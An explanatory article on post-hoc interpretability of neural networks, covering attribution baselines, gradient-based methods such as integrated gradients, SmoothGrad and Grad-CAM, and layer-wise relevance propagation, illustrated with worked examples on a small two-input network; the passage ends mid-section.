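# Post-hoc interpretability: identifying the input variables that drive a trained model's decisions

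## What it means to explain a trained model by its inputs

Post-hoc interpretability is the area of machine learning concerned with explaining a model after training. Given one of the model's decisions, such as the category it assigns to a photograph or the risk it estimates from a patient's blood values, the aim is to find out which input variables the decision was based on. An input variable, or feature, is one unit of what the model receives, such as a pixel, a word or a laboratory value. The usual result is a numerical relevance score, or attribution, for each input variable. When the input is an image or a text, people usually overlay the scores on it in color to produce a heatmap, also called a saliency map.

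In the tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) start from a trained model and try to explain its predictions in terms a person can readily understand, such as the input variables. In this "post-hoc" setting, the person explaining the model did not have full control over its structure and may not know who trained it or how, as with the ready-made, downloadable networks the tutorial mentions. The alternative, which is sometimes better, is to build a model with a transparent structure from the start.

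### The model as a function

To explain a trained model, we treat it as a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x1, ..., xd) and returns a single number, the output score. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, describe this score as the amount of evidence for or against a class. The decision comes from comparing the score with a threshold or, when there are many classes, with the scores of the other classes. A network that sorts images into a thousand categories is therefore treated as a thousand such functions, which share most of their computation.

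A deep neural network computes its function in layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and what a single neuron does is quite simple. It multiplies each number arriving from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. In symbols, neuron k computes

a_k = σ( Σ_j a_j w_jk + b_k ),

where the a_j are the outputs of the layer below, the w_jk are the weights, b_k is the bias and σ is the nonlinear function. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero: σ(z) = max(0, z). Training adjusts the weights and biases step by step until the outputs fit the examples, and after that they stay fixed.

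A trained model's arithmetic is open to inspection but too long for a person to follow. VGG-16, a well-established image network, takes in 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels and combines them through many layers, and nobody can tell from the weights why it classified a particular photograph as "boat".

The gradient of f at an input x is a list of d numbers, one for each input variable. Each number is the rate at which the output score changes when that variable changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Training uses the same kind of calculation, so standard software computes gradients with little extra work.

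Montavon and colleagues use a two-input network small enough to work through by hand. It returns the larger of two non-negative numbers, f(x1, x2) = max(x1, x2). Its hidden layer has three ReLU neurons, which compute max(0, x1 − x2), max(0, x2 − x1) and max(0, x1 + x2). The output neuron multiplies each of these by 0.5 and adds the products. Its ReLU changes nothing because the sum is never negative. For the input (3, 1), the hidden neurons give 2, 0 and 4, and the output is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3.

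### Why high accuracy does not settle the matter

Montavon and colleagues name two applications, medicine and self-driving cars, where the model's reliance on the correct features "must be guaranteed". A good test result may not show this. Developers usually measure a model's accuracy on examples held back from training, but those examples usually come from the same collection as the training data. If the collection contains an artefact, an accidental cue that goes along with the right answer, the model can score well by using the cue, and the test will not reveal it. Such a cue is called a shortcut. For example, one image classifier recognized horses by a copyright tag.

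*Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates* (Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi, 2014), which the tutorial cites, examines this problem in gene expression data. In its example, a researcher combines measurements of cancer patients from their own laboratory with a public data set of healthy volunteers, so any technical difference between the two data sets also separates the sick from the healthy. To measure the harm, Soneson and colleagues simulated data in which the processing batch was associated with the group to varying degrees. They trained several well-known kinds of classifier and estimated their accuracy by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing. When no gene truly differed between the groups, the estimate was approximately unbiased only if batch and group were completely unconnected. In the other cases, a widely used statistical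 correction for batch effects did not remove the bias.

*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with real images. Photoacoustic imaging maps how tissue absorbs light, using laser pulses and ultrasound detectors. Four devices of the same make and model left different traces in their images. Even after the researchers corrected the known artefacts, a network identified without error which of two devices had produced a patient's image. The researchers then trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease on data in which device and diagnosis were correlated. These networks did well on test data that preserved or strengthened the correlation, and got steadily worse as it weakened or reversed.

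The heatmaps showed the same pattern. Without the correlation, the high scores lay mainly in the central tissue, where one would expect physiological differences. As the correlation in the training data grew, they moved toward the area above the skin and the edges of the image, where device noise is most visible. This is fairly good evidence that heatmaps can expose a shortcut, although the researchers already knew where the noise was, and an artefact that nobody suspects would be harder to identify.

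Accuracy can also be misleading when there is no artefact. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that is the classic model of chaos. Because the equations are known, the researchers could calculate how each variable affects the outcome and compare this with what the network had learned. The forecasts explained 99.99 percent of the variance in the test data, but the network's dependence on its inputs could differ most from the physics where its forecasts were best.

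### Interpreting a class and explaining a decision

The tutorial distinguishes "interpretation" from "explanation". An interpretation translates an abstract concept that the model has learned, such as the class "boat", into a form that a person can look at or read. An explanation is the set of features that contributed to the model's decision about a single example. Both require inputs that people can understand, such as images and text, rather than undocumented measurements or word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which many models represent words. Whether people can understand an input also depends on their expertise. Samek and colleagues discuss a model that predicts the strength of concrete from its composition, where everyone understands "water" and "age" but perhaps only an expert understands "blast furnace slag".

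Researchers differ in how they use "interpretability" and "explainability". Higgs and colleagues, for instance, reserve "interpretability" for models that one can understand directly and use "explainability" for methods applied after training.

Both of the tutorial's senses of understanding are functional. Montavon and colleagues want to characterize how the model behaves as a black box, without explaining its inner workings. Mechanistic interpretability studies those inner workings by identifying the computations that parts of the network carry out. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish the question of what a model computes from that of which features mattered for a given prediction. One can correctly identify the features that mattered without knowing what the model computes. Some explanation methods use the network's layers in their calculations,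 but they do so to score the inputs.

Interpretation in the tutorial's sense works mainly by activation maximization, a search for an input that makes the network respond as strongly as possible. For a class c, the goal is to find the input x that maximizes log p(c | x) − λ‖x‖², where p(c | x) is the probability the network assigns to the class and the second term penalizes extreme inputs. Gradient ascent changes the input while the network's weights stay fixed, and the result is a prototype of the class. With this simple penalty, image prototypes are mostly gray with a few edges and patches of color, and many look unnatural. Researchers get more realistic prototypes by replacing the penalty with a statistical model of real data, or by searching only among images that a generative network can produce. Montavon and colleagues tried all three approaches on handwritten digits. The network classified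 every prototype with full certainty, but only the two more elaborate approaches gave sharp, realistic digits. When the purpose is to check the network, however, a data model that is too strong can hide the failures one is looking for.

A prototype is a global result because it concerns the model's response to a class as a whole, whereas an explanation of one decision is local. Montavon and colleagues move from global to local explanation by noting that a class may have several quite different kinds of member, so no single prototype represents it. Penalizing distance from a particular example can keep the prototype near it, but as the penalty grows, the prototype turns into the example and contains no information. It is then more useful to ask which features of the example make it representative of the class, and relevance scores are meant to answer this.

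Someone who has to defend or contest a particular decision needs a local explanation. Samek and colleagues note that prototypes help little in understanding an example near the decision boundary. But a single heatmap is weak evidence about the model's general behavior. Understanding that behavior requires explaining many decisions and combining the results, which can lose information. Higgs and colleagues summed the absolute values of their scores across several outputs to estimate overall importance. This discarded the signs, which distinguished the families of methods most sharply in their comparison.

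### Three choices that fix the question

The question "Which inputs mattered?" is definite only once someone has decided which output to explain, what to count as one input, and what to compare the input with. Sarpong and Commey include these decisions in the first three items of a ten-item checklist for reporting relevance scores. In their view, every method of this kind relies on assumptions, and a heatmap published without them cannot be properly interpreted.

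**Target score.** Most methods explain a single number, so users must select or combine the outputs of a model that has many. For a classifier, the obvious choice is the winning class's score, either raw or converted to a probability. These can give different results because the probabilities of all classes add up to one. A group of pixels can therefore raise the probability of "boat" just by lowering another class's score.

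People often want to know why a model chose one class over another, and then the difference between the two classes' scores is a better target to explain than a single score. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) applied this to an image network that tends to confuse beagles with English foxhounds. It scored visual concepts extracted from inside the network, whereas most methods score pixels, but the reason for explaining the difference applies to both. Several concepts that strongly supported "beagle" also supported "foxhound", presumably because they indicate hounds in general, so their effects partly canceled in the difference. One concept that ranked high for the beagle score alone mattered much less for telling the two breeds apart, and another supported the foxhound.

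Choosing what to explain is harder for language models because their output is text. If the answer is a single word, a contrast between two possible answers still works well. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) explains the log-odds of the answer HIGH against the answer LOW, so a positive score counts toward high risk and a negative one toward low. Longer answers are harder to handle. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the first token (a word or piece of a word) at which a model's answer went wrong, and explained the difference between its score and that of a token that would have corrected the answer. They could find a suitable pair for only 17 to 41 percent of the failures they collected, depending on the benchmark. They concluded that the technique is informative for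 some failures but not universally applicable.

**Input units.** A color photograph typically reaches a network as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. One can score each number, add the three scores to get a score for the pixel, or add the scores of many pixels to get a score for a region. Montavon and colleagues call this adding of scores pooling. It is particularly convenient when the original scores add up to the target score, because the pooled scores then add up to it too. In one study they describe, researchers pooled the scores into two regions, the box around an object and the rest of the image, to measure how much a model relied on the object's surroundings.

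Pooling can also hide the influence of individual inputs. If one word in a sentence scores +2 and another −2, the sentence scores zero, the same as a sentence that played no part in the decision. Sarpong and Commey therefore want authors to state how they grouped the inputs, since scores for pixels, regions, tokens and words are not directly comparable without that information.

Dividing a model's output among its inputs involves comparing the actual input with a **baseline**, an input or set of inputs that stands for the absence of information. Saying that a high blood sugar value contributed to a prediction means that the prediction would have been different with another value in its place. The size of the contribution depends on which value is substituted. Using the average patient's value could give a quite different score from using the same patient's value last year.

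Sarpong and Commey give a small example of how an explanation depends on the baseline. Let f(x1, x2) = x1 · x2, and explain the output 1 at the input (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the baseline, the output rises from 0 to 1, but changing either variable alone would leave it at 0, and two standard methods both give each variable a score of 1/2. With (1, 0) as the baseline, the output again rises from 0 to 1, but only x2 has changed, so x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 1. Neither answer is a mistake, and they differ only because the baselines differ.

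Common baselines are all zeros, the average of the data, a blurred copy of the image, or a sample of real examples. It is not always obvious which of them represents "no information". An all-zero image is typically black, but in a photograph of a black cat, the black pixels are informative. The Lorenz system that Higgs and colleagues studied never visits the all-zero state, but once the variables are rescaled to have averages of zero, all zeros represents the average state. Some methods have a baseline built into their formula, so users can apply them without noticing that there was a choice.

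The difficulty is greater for text, because there is no natural blank word. It is smaller for the model described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which was trained to fill in masked words and so learned to treat the mask symbol as a missing word. Ordinary language models learn to predict the next token and have no such trained baseline. To explain these models, *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the tokens under study with the marker that normally ends a text. This makes the comparison explicit, though a model may not treat a row of end markers in the middle of a prompt as an absence of information.

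Their work is also a good example of a fully specified question. The target score is the log-probability of one fixed response. The units are tokens, whose scores can be summed over names, sentences or passages. The baseline is the same prompt with the end markers put in. Each token gets a positive or negative score, and the scores add up to the difference in log-probability between the original prompt and the baseline.

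### What makes it a car, and what makes it more of a car

What it means for an input to matter remains ambiguous. Montavon and colleagues distinguish between asking what makes an image a car, which concerns the model's score as it stands, and asking what makes it more or less a car, which concerns how the score would change if the pixels changed.

Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers to illustrate the difference between pixels that would raise a classification score if changed and pixels that support the classification. Changing the flower pixels to uncover more of the bird would most probably raise the score for "rooster", but the flowers are not evidence of a rooster. In this example, the network classifies the image as a rooster because of the red comb and wattle.

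Higgs and colleagues compared scores that consist of the gradient alone with scores that use the inputs' values to attribute the output to them. The correlation between the two kinds of score was between −0.08 and 0.02 with signs included, and at most 0.35 with signs ignored. The system had only three variables and the figures may well differ elsewhere, but they make it hard to treat one kind of score as an approximation of the other.

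Both questions are useful in practice. If a model predicts that a patient is healthy, a doctor may want to check that the prediction rests on relevant clinical information, which requires knowing how much each input contributed to the score. If the model predicts poor health, the doctor may prefer to know which changes to the inputs would improve the score. Samek and colleagues suggest in their 2020 review that such an explanation could hint at possible therapies, though a change that improves the model's score does not necessarily improve the patient's health.

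The three choices are easy to make for the small network that returns the larger of two numbers. Its single output is the target score, the input units are x1 and x2, and a natural baseline is (0, 0), where the output is 0. At the input (3, 1), the output is 3 higher than at the baseline, and the methods differ in how they divide this 3 between x1 and x2.

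## Scores computed from gradients

Gradients are the cheapest source of relevance scores for a neural network. Sensitivity analysis squares the gradient:

R_i(x) = (∂f/∂x_i)²

An input variable gets a high score if a small change in it would change the output a lot. Montavon and colleagues mention uses in medical diagnosis, ecological modeling and predicting which chemicals cause mutations.

Sensitivity analysis explains variation in the output (what would make the image more or less of a car), not the output's value. The scores add up to ‖∇f(x)‖², the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steep the function is at x. In the network that returns the larger of two numbers, a slight increase in x1 at the input (3, 1) raises the output by the same amount, and a slight change in x2 does nothing. The gradient is therefore (1, 0), and so are the scores. They add up to 1, while the output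 is 3. At (300, 1), the output would be 300 and the scores would still be (1, 0).

Squaring also removes the gradient's sign, and whether this matters depends on the data. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that the handwritten digits in a common test set are always white, so a positive gradient is evidence for the class. In photographs, a ball may be darker or lighter than its background, and the sign of the gradient changes accordingly. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer heatmaps of photographs by using absolute values.

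### Gradient times input

To explain the output itself, one can start from a root point, an input x̃ at which f is zero, and write f as a first-order Taylor expansion around it:

f(x) = Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i at x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i) + higher-order terms

The expansion has no constant term because x̃ is chosen so that f(x̃) = 0. Each first-order term is the relevance score of one input variable. Montavon and colleagues call this method simple Taylor decomposition. The higher-order terms come from the function's curvature and are usually not zero, so in general the scores account for only part of the output.

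In a ReLU network without biases, the higher-order terms vanish. Suppose we multiply all the inputs by a positive number t. Every weighted sum in the first layer is then t times as large and keeps its sign, so the same neurons stay active and their outputs also grow by the factor t. The same happens in each later layer, and therefore f(tx) = t·f(x). On the line from x toward zero, the network behaves as one fixed linear function: its gradient stays the same while its value shrinks to nothing. With a root point on this line, arbitrarily close to zero, the scores become

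R_i(x) = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i,

and they add up to exactly f(x). The small example network has no biases, so at (3, 1) gradient times input gives (3 · 1, 1 · 0) = (3, 0), which adds up to the output.

Most trained networks have biases, and then the sum of gradient times input over all the input variables can differ from the output. For f(x) = max(0, x − 1) at x = 2, the output is 1 but gradient times input is 2. Sarpong and Commey describe FullGrad, a method that adds the contributions of the biases as separate terms so that the total equals the output.

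Multiplying by the input also gives black pixels a score of zero if zero stands for black, so a black ball on a white background can never receive a score, however much the network relies on it. Some of the sharpness of these heatmaps comes from the photograph itself. Smilkov and colleagues also warn that an edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the heatmap even where the gradient has none.

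### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient at a single point can badly understate an input's role. For example, the model f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) outputs 0.993 at x = 1. Since f(0) = 0 and x is the only input, all of that output is due to x. But the curve is nearly flat at x = 1, an effect known as saturation, and the gradient there is 5·exp(−5), or about 0.034. Gradient times input is therefore also about 0.034, and the sensitivity score is about 0.001.

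Image networks saturate too. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) gradually blended from a baseline image to each photograph and plotted a network's score for the correct class. The score rose early and then hardly changed, so the gradient at the full photograph contained little information about what had raised the score.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which accumulates the gradient all the way from the baseline x′ to the input x:

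IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The model receives the baseline at α = 0, the actual input at α = 1, and a blend of the two in between. The integral is the average gradient over all the blends, and multiplying it by x_i − x′_i converts this average slope into the change in output attributed to x_i. In the saturation example with baseline 0, the integral of 5·exp(−5α) from 0 to 1 is 1 − exp(−5), so the score is about 0.993, which equals the whole output.

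Integrated gradients is complete, meaning that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). Let g(α) be the output for the blend at α. By the chain rule, the derivative g′(α) is the sum over all variables of (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i at that blend. Integrating each term from 0 to 1 gives that variable's score, so the scores add up to the integral of g′, which is g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′).

Software replaces the integral with a sum over m equally spaced blends. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximated the integral to within 5 percent, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking whether the scores add up to the difference in output and increasing m if they do not. In the saturation example, their formula gives 0.874 with 20 steps, which is 12 percent too low, and 0.985 with 300. A single step gives 0.034 again, because gradient times input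 is the one-step version of integrated gradients from a zero baseline.

However, the check cannot show that the total has been divided correctly, because every path from the baseline to the input gives the same total. In the two-input network, raising x1 from 0 to 3 and then x2 from 0 to 1 gives scores of (3, 0), because the output rises only during the first move. Raising x2 first gives (2, 1), because x2 takes the output from 0 to 1 and x1 then takes it from 1 to 3. Integrated gradients from zero follows the straight line, where x1 is always larger, so it gives (3, 0).

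The main argument for the straight line is symmetry. If two variables play interchangeable roles in the function and have equal values in both the input and the baseline, they should get equal scores. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only single path that guarantees this. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give four sets of conditions that do single out the method within a class of alternatives.

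One can still reject the conditions. For the function min(x1, x2), with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients credits x1 with the entire output of 1. Averaging over the two orders in which the variables can be changed from baseline to input gives each of them 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective".

The method also helped with debugging. In a network that predicted the activity of molecules, several atoms received identical scores despite having different neighbors, which led the researchers to a flaw in how the architecture combined information about atoms and bonds. In a network that classified questions by the type of answer they call for, the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question.

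### How the baseline changes the answer

Because of the factor x_i − x′_i, an input variable that equals its baseline value scores zero. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's recorded level is 0 and the baseline is all zeros, blood sugar gets no credit for the high predicted risk, although such a level would be fatal. In images, pixels that match the baseline color score zero.

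A different baseline can also turn a zero score into a negative one. Suppose the input to the two-input network moves in a straight line from (0, 2), where the output is 2, to (3, 1), where it is 3. For the first half of the path, x2 is larger, and the output falls by 0.5 as x2 drops from 2 to 1.5. For the second half, x1 is larger, and the output rises by 1.5 as x1 goes from 1.5 to 3. The scores are (1.5, −0.5), compared with (3, 0) from the zero baseline.

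Sturmfels and colleagues went through the alternatives for images and found a weakness in each:

- The valid image farthest from the original avoids the blind spot, but it contains a lot of information about the original and so hardly represents an absence.
- A blurred copy is a more intuitive picture of missing information, but it favors fine detail, since pixels that resemble their neighbors barely change when blurred.
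- Random noise will match some pixels by chance and hide them.
- Averaging over many baselines drawn from the training data, a variant called expected gradients, largely removes the blind spot, but it needs more samples before the scores add up properly.

The researchers compared baselines on 1,000 images by removing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how much the network's output fell. Training images and uniform noise did well, but so did the blurred baseline, particularly when the researchers removed pixels by blurring them. They did not name a best baseline.

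The choice of baseline can make a large difference. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports results for 500 images on DiffID, a measure on which higher is better. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a black image (the usual default) as baseline, 0.272 with the average color and 0.304 with a blurred copy. The paper's own method, which takes a different path from baseline to input, stayed between 0.314 and 0.345.

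Specialists can often choose a better baseline than a generic default. To explain why a network found a tumor in a microscope slide, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) takes the baseline from slides without tumors, a comparison that a pathologist would recognize. It avoids a vector of zeros, which may have an unintended meaning for the network, and an average slide, which tends to resemble the more common class. When no such comparison is available, it seems sensible to run at least two baselines, because a finding that appears with only one depends on the choice of baseline. For a network that detects depression from brain recordings, *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) used a flat signal and random noise with the mean and variance of real recordings.

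### Jumps, noise and SmoothGrad

The scores can change abruptly when the output does not. If the input of the two-number network moves from (3, 2.99) to (3, 3.01), the output goes from 3 to 3.01, but the sensitivity scores jump from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and both gradient times input and integrated gradients from zero jump from (3, 0) to (0, 3.01). If the two numbers were laboratory values, an ordinary measurement error could reverse the explanation. Montavon and colleagues consider continuity a basic requirement and show that the scores change gradually with deep Taylor decomposition, a method that passes scores backward through the network.

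Large ReLU networks have many such switching points. Smilkov and colleagues gradually altered a photograph by amounts too small for a person to see. The network classified every version correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel fluctuated sharply as the image changed. These fluctuations probably explain much of the speckle in raw gradient heatmaps, where seemingly random pixels are highlighted.

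Their remedy, SmoothGrad, has three steps:

1. Make n copies of the input and add different random Gaussian noise to each.
2. Compute the gradient for each copy.
3. Average the n gradients.

For photographs, they found that noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. The same averaging can be applied to integrated gradients.

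SmoothGrad loses locality. Sarpong and Commey show that the averaged gradient is the exact gradient of a different function, the model's output averaged over noisy inputs. This no longer holds if one averages absolute values. For the two-number network at (3, 1), with noise of standard deviation 1, the result is about (0.92, 0.08). The second variable gets a nonzero score because it is the larger one in some noisy copies, although a small change to it at (3, 1) has no effect. As x2 overtakes x1, the scores now pass smoothly through (0.5, 0.5) instead of jumping.

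The noise level sets this trade-off, and users choose it by hand or by rule of thumb. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* that the usual choices leave some gradient noise in place. Smilkov and colleagues judged their heatmaps mostly by eye, and they acknowledge that scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case a cleaner heatmap would be less accurate.

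### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM avoids pixel noise by scoring regions. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responded at each position. In the last convolutional layer the filters tend to respond to meaningful things such as parts of objects, and the grid still preserves roughly where they are. The method works as follows:

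1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps A^k of the last convolutional layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score, before its conversion to a probability, with respect to every number in those maps.
3. Average the gradient over all positions of each map to get one weight per map, α_k.
4. Add up the maps, each multiplied by its weight, and set negative values to zero: ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k).
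5. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image.

For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM's heatmap for "cat" covers the cat and its heatmap for "dog" covers the dog, whereas some of the finer-grained methods produce nearly the same picture for both. But the heatmap is coarse. In VGG-16 it has 14 × 14 cells for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, so each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels. It can show that the network used the cat, but not whether it used the stripes or the ears. Selvaraju and colleagues tried to restore the detail by multiplying the heatmap by one from guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method. However, guided backpropagation produces similar pictures even after the network's weights are randomized, so the added detail is poor evidence about the network.

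Step 3 causes a more serious problem. Suppose a feature map has the value 2 at two positions, and the gradient is +3 at the first and −1 at the second, so the first position supports the class and the second counts against it. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM gives both positions a score of 2. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, instead multiply each value by its own gradient, which gives 6 and −2. They prove that for networks with a single fully connected layer after the convolutions, the class score is the sum of all such products plus a constant. If the network averages each feature map before that layer, the two methods produce the same heatmap.

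Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested how much this matters. They trained a variant of VGG-16 with some connections permanently set to zero, so that the bottom 24 percent of the image could not affect the output. The right answer was still among its top five predictions for 87.0 percent of images, compared with 90.4 percent for an unrestricted version. They then gave it images with one animal in the bottom strip and another of the same kind above it. The norm of the Grad-CAM heatmap within the bottom strip was about 22 percent of the norm of the whole heatmap. It should have been zero, as it was with HiResCAM.

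But HiResCAM left the bottom 61 percent of the image blank, although the network could use more than half of that area. Each cell in the last feature map depends on pixels well outside the block it covers when the map is enlarged, so neither method's heatmap has exact borders.

### When to use a gradient method

All of these methods need access to the model's internals, or at least to software that can differentiate it, so they cannot explain a commercial model that returns only its answers. They also do not work for decision trees, whose output changes in steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. In both cases the scores have to come from changing the inputs and observing the output.

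Cost is rarely an obstacle when one does have access:

| Method | Gradient computations per decision | What the user must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis, gradient times input | 1 | Nothing further |
| Grad-CAM | 1, stopping at the chosen layer | The layer |
| SmoothGrad | About 50 | Noise level, number of copies |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300, sometimes 1,000 | Baseline, number of steps |

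The type of input matters more. For a convolutional image network, Grad-CAM or HiResCAM is enough to find which object the network used. A small lesion or a distant traffic light may fit inside a single cell of the heatmap, so finding it requires pixel scores.

Words can't be changed by small amounts, so for text these methods take gradients with respect to each word's embedding and add up the results across its dimensions. Sundararajan and colleagues used an all-zero embedding as the baseline. It doesn't correspond to any word, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero.

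Gradients suit continuous measurements such as blood values well. The plain gradient, with its sign, is enough to show a doctor how a slight change in one value would affect the predicted risk. Integrated gradients, with a healthy person's values as the baseline, is the better choice for explaining why a patient's predicted risk is higher than that person's. It suits yes/no variables less well because the path from the baseline to the patient's values passes through intermediate values, such as 0.5 for smoking status, that do not occur in the training data.

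## Scores passed backward through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a network's output among its inputs by working backward through the layers. It splits the target score at the output neuron among the neurons in the layer below, then splits each of their shares again, and continues until it reaches the input variables. Bach, Binder and colleagues developed LRP for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). Unlike the gradient methods, LRP does not require a differentiable model. Bach and colleagues also applied it to older classifiers that count local visual patterns, including one with a discontinuous weighting scheme.

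Suppose neuron k has relevance R_k, and let R_{j←k} be the share it passes to neuron j in the layer below. LRP requires that

Σ_j R_{j←k} = R_k  and  R_j = Σ_k R_{j←k}.

Each neuron's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from the layer above, and it passes all of that relevance on. Montavon and colleagues compare this property, called local conservation, to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into each junction equals the current flowing out. Since no layer gains or loses relevance, the input scores add up to the output.

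Conservation alone does not make an explanation meaningful. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out that the scores would still add up if every pixel got an equal share of the output, or if the first pixel got all of it. Bach and colleagues give the less obvious example of dividing the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. Every input then gets a score with the same sign as the output, so no input can count against the decision. The explanation therefore depends on the propagation rule, the formula by which a neuron divides its relevance.

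### How a neuron divides its relevance

In the forward pass, neuron j contributes a_j w_jk to the sum that neuron k computes. The plain rule, LRP-0, divides R_k in proportion to these contributions:

R_{j←k} = (a_j w_jk / Σ_j a_j w_jk) · R_k

Samek and colleagues show that in a ReLU network without biases, using this rule in every layer gives the same scores as gradient times input, so the scores are just as noisy. The rule also becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. For example, if a neuron with relevance 1 receives contributions of 10 and −9.9, their sum is 0.1 and the shares are 100 and −99.

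The ε-rule prevents this by adding a small number ε, of the same sign, to the denominator. With ε = 1, the shares in the example become about 9.1 and −9.0. They add up to only 0.09 because ε absorbs the rest of the relevance. A very large ε absorbs nearly all of it. The neuron's bias also absorbs relevance if it is included in the denominator.

The αβ-rule treats excitatory and inhibitory contributions separately:

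R_j = Σ_k ( α · a_j w_jk⁺ / Σ_j a_j w_jk⁺ − β · a_j w_jk⁻ / Σ_j a_j w_jk⁻ ) · R_k,  with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0

Here w⁺ keeps the positive weights and sets the others to zero, and w⁻ does the same for the negative weights. With α = 1 and β = 0, all the relevance goes to the inputs that excited the neuron. With α = 2 and β = 1, a neuron with relevance 1, one excitatory input and one inhibitory input passes 2 to the first and −1 to the second. A neuron without inhibitory inputs would pass on twice what it received, but this should be rare in a large network, where most neurons have inputs of both signs. Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign and the condition α + β = 1, so β = 1 here corresponds to β = −1 in their paper. Reusing published settings correctly requires knowing which convention they follow.

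The γ-rule replaces each weight w in the plain rule with w + γw⁺, which favors positive contributions without discarding the negative ones. Setting γ to zero gives the plain rule, and a very large γ gives almost the same result as α = 1, β = 0.

### One layer in four computations

The network from the earlier sections computes

f(x1, x2) = 0.5 max(0, x1 − x2) + 0.5 max(0, x2 − x1) + 0.5 max(0, x1 + x2).

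At (3, 1), the hidden neurons output 2, 0 and 4. After multiplication by 0.5, they contribute 1, 0 and 2 to the output of 3, and these contributions are their relevance. With α = 1 and β = 0, four computations pass this relevance down to the inputs:

1. z_k = Σ_j a_j w_jk⁺ adds up the excitatory contributions to each hidden neuron, giving 3, 1 and 4.
2. s_k = R_k / z_k gives 1/3, 0 and 1/2.
3. c_j = Σ_k w_jk⁺ s_k carries these ratios back through the weights, giving 5/6 for x1 and 1/2 for x2.
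4. R_j = a_j c_j multiplies by the inputs, giving 2.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2.

Step 1 is an ordinary forward pass through a copy of the layer with its negative weights and biases set to zero. Step 3 is the usual backward pass through that copy. Programmers can therefore use the fast routines already in deep learning software, including those for convolutional layers.

The scores also change continuously with the input. At (3, 3), only the third hidden neuron is active, and its relevance of 3 splits equally between the two inputs, giving each 1.5. Whenever x1 is at least as large as x2, the scores are x1 − x2/2 and x2/2, so they don't jump between (3, 1) and (3, 3). The scores are (1.505, 1.495) at (3, 2.99) and (1.5, 1.51) at (3, 3.01), whereas gradient times input jumps between these two points.

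At (3, 1), the result also equals the average over the two orders of raising x1 and x2 from zero. However, it depends on how the network is built. For non-negative inputs, max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2) computes the same function, but the same rule gives (2, 1) instead of (2.5, 0.5). Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, object that two networks with identical outputs for every input should get identical explanations, a requirement they call implementation invariance. Since the two networks reach their answer by different steps, different explanations are reasonable if the goal is to describe the computation, but harder to justify if the goal is to identify which inputs the output depended on.

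### Special rules for the input layer

The rule with α = 1 and β = 0 assumes that the values entering a layer are never negative. This is true of ReLU outputs but not of all raw inputs. It would also give a black pixel coded as zero no relevance, a problem already familiar from gradient times input. For pixels with values between a minimum l_i and a maximum h_i, Montavon and colleagues therefore derive another rule, the z^B-rule:

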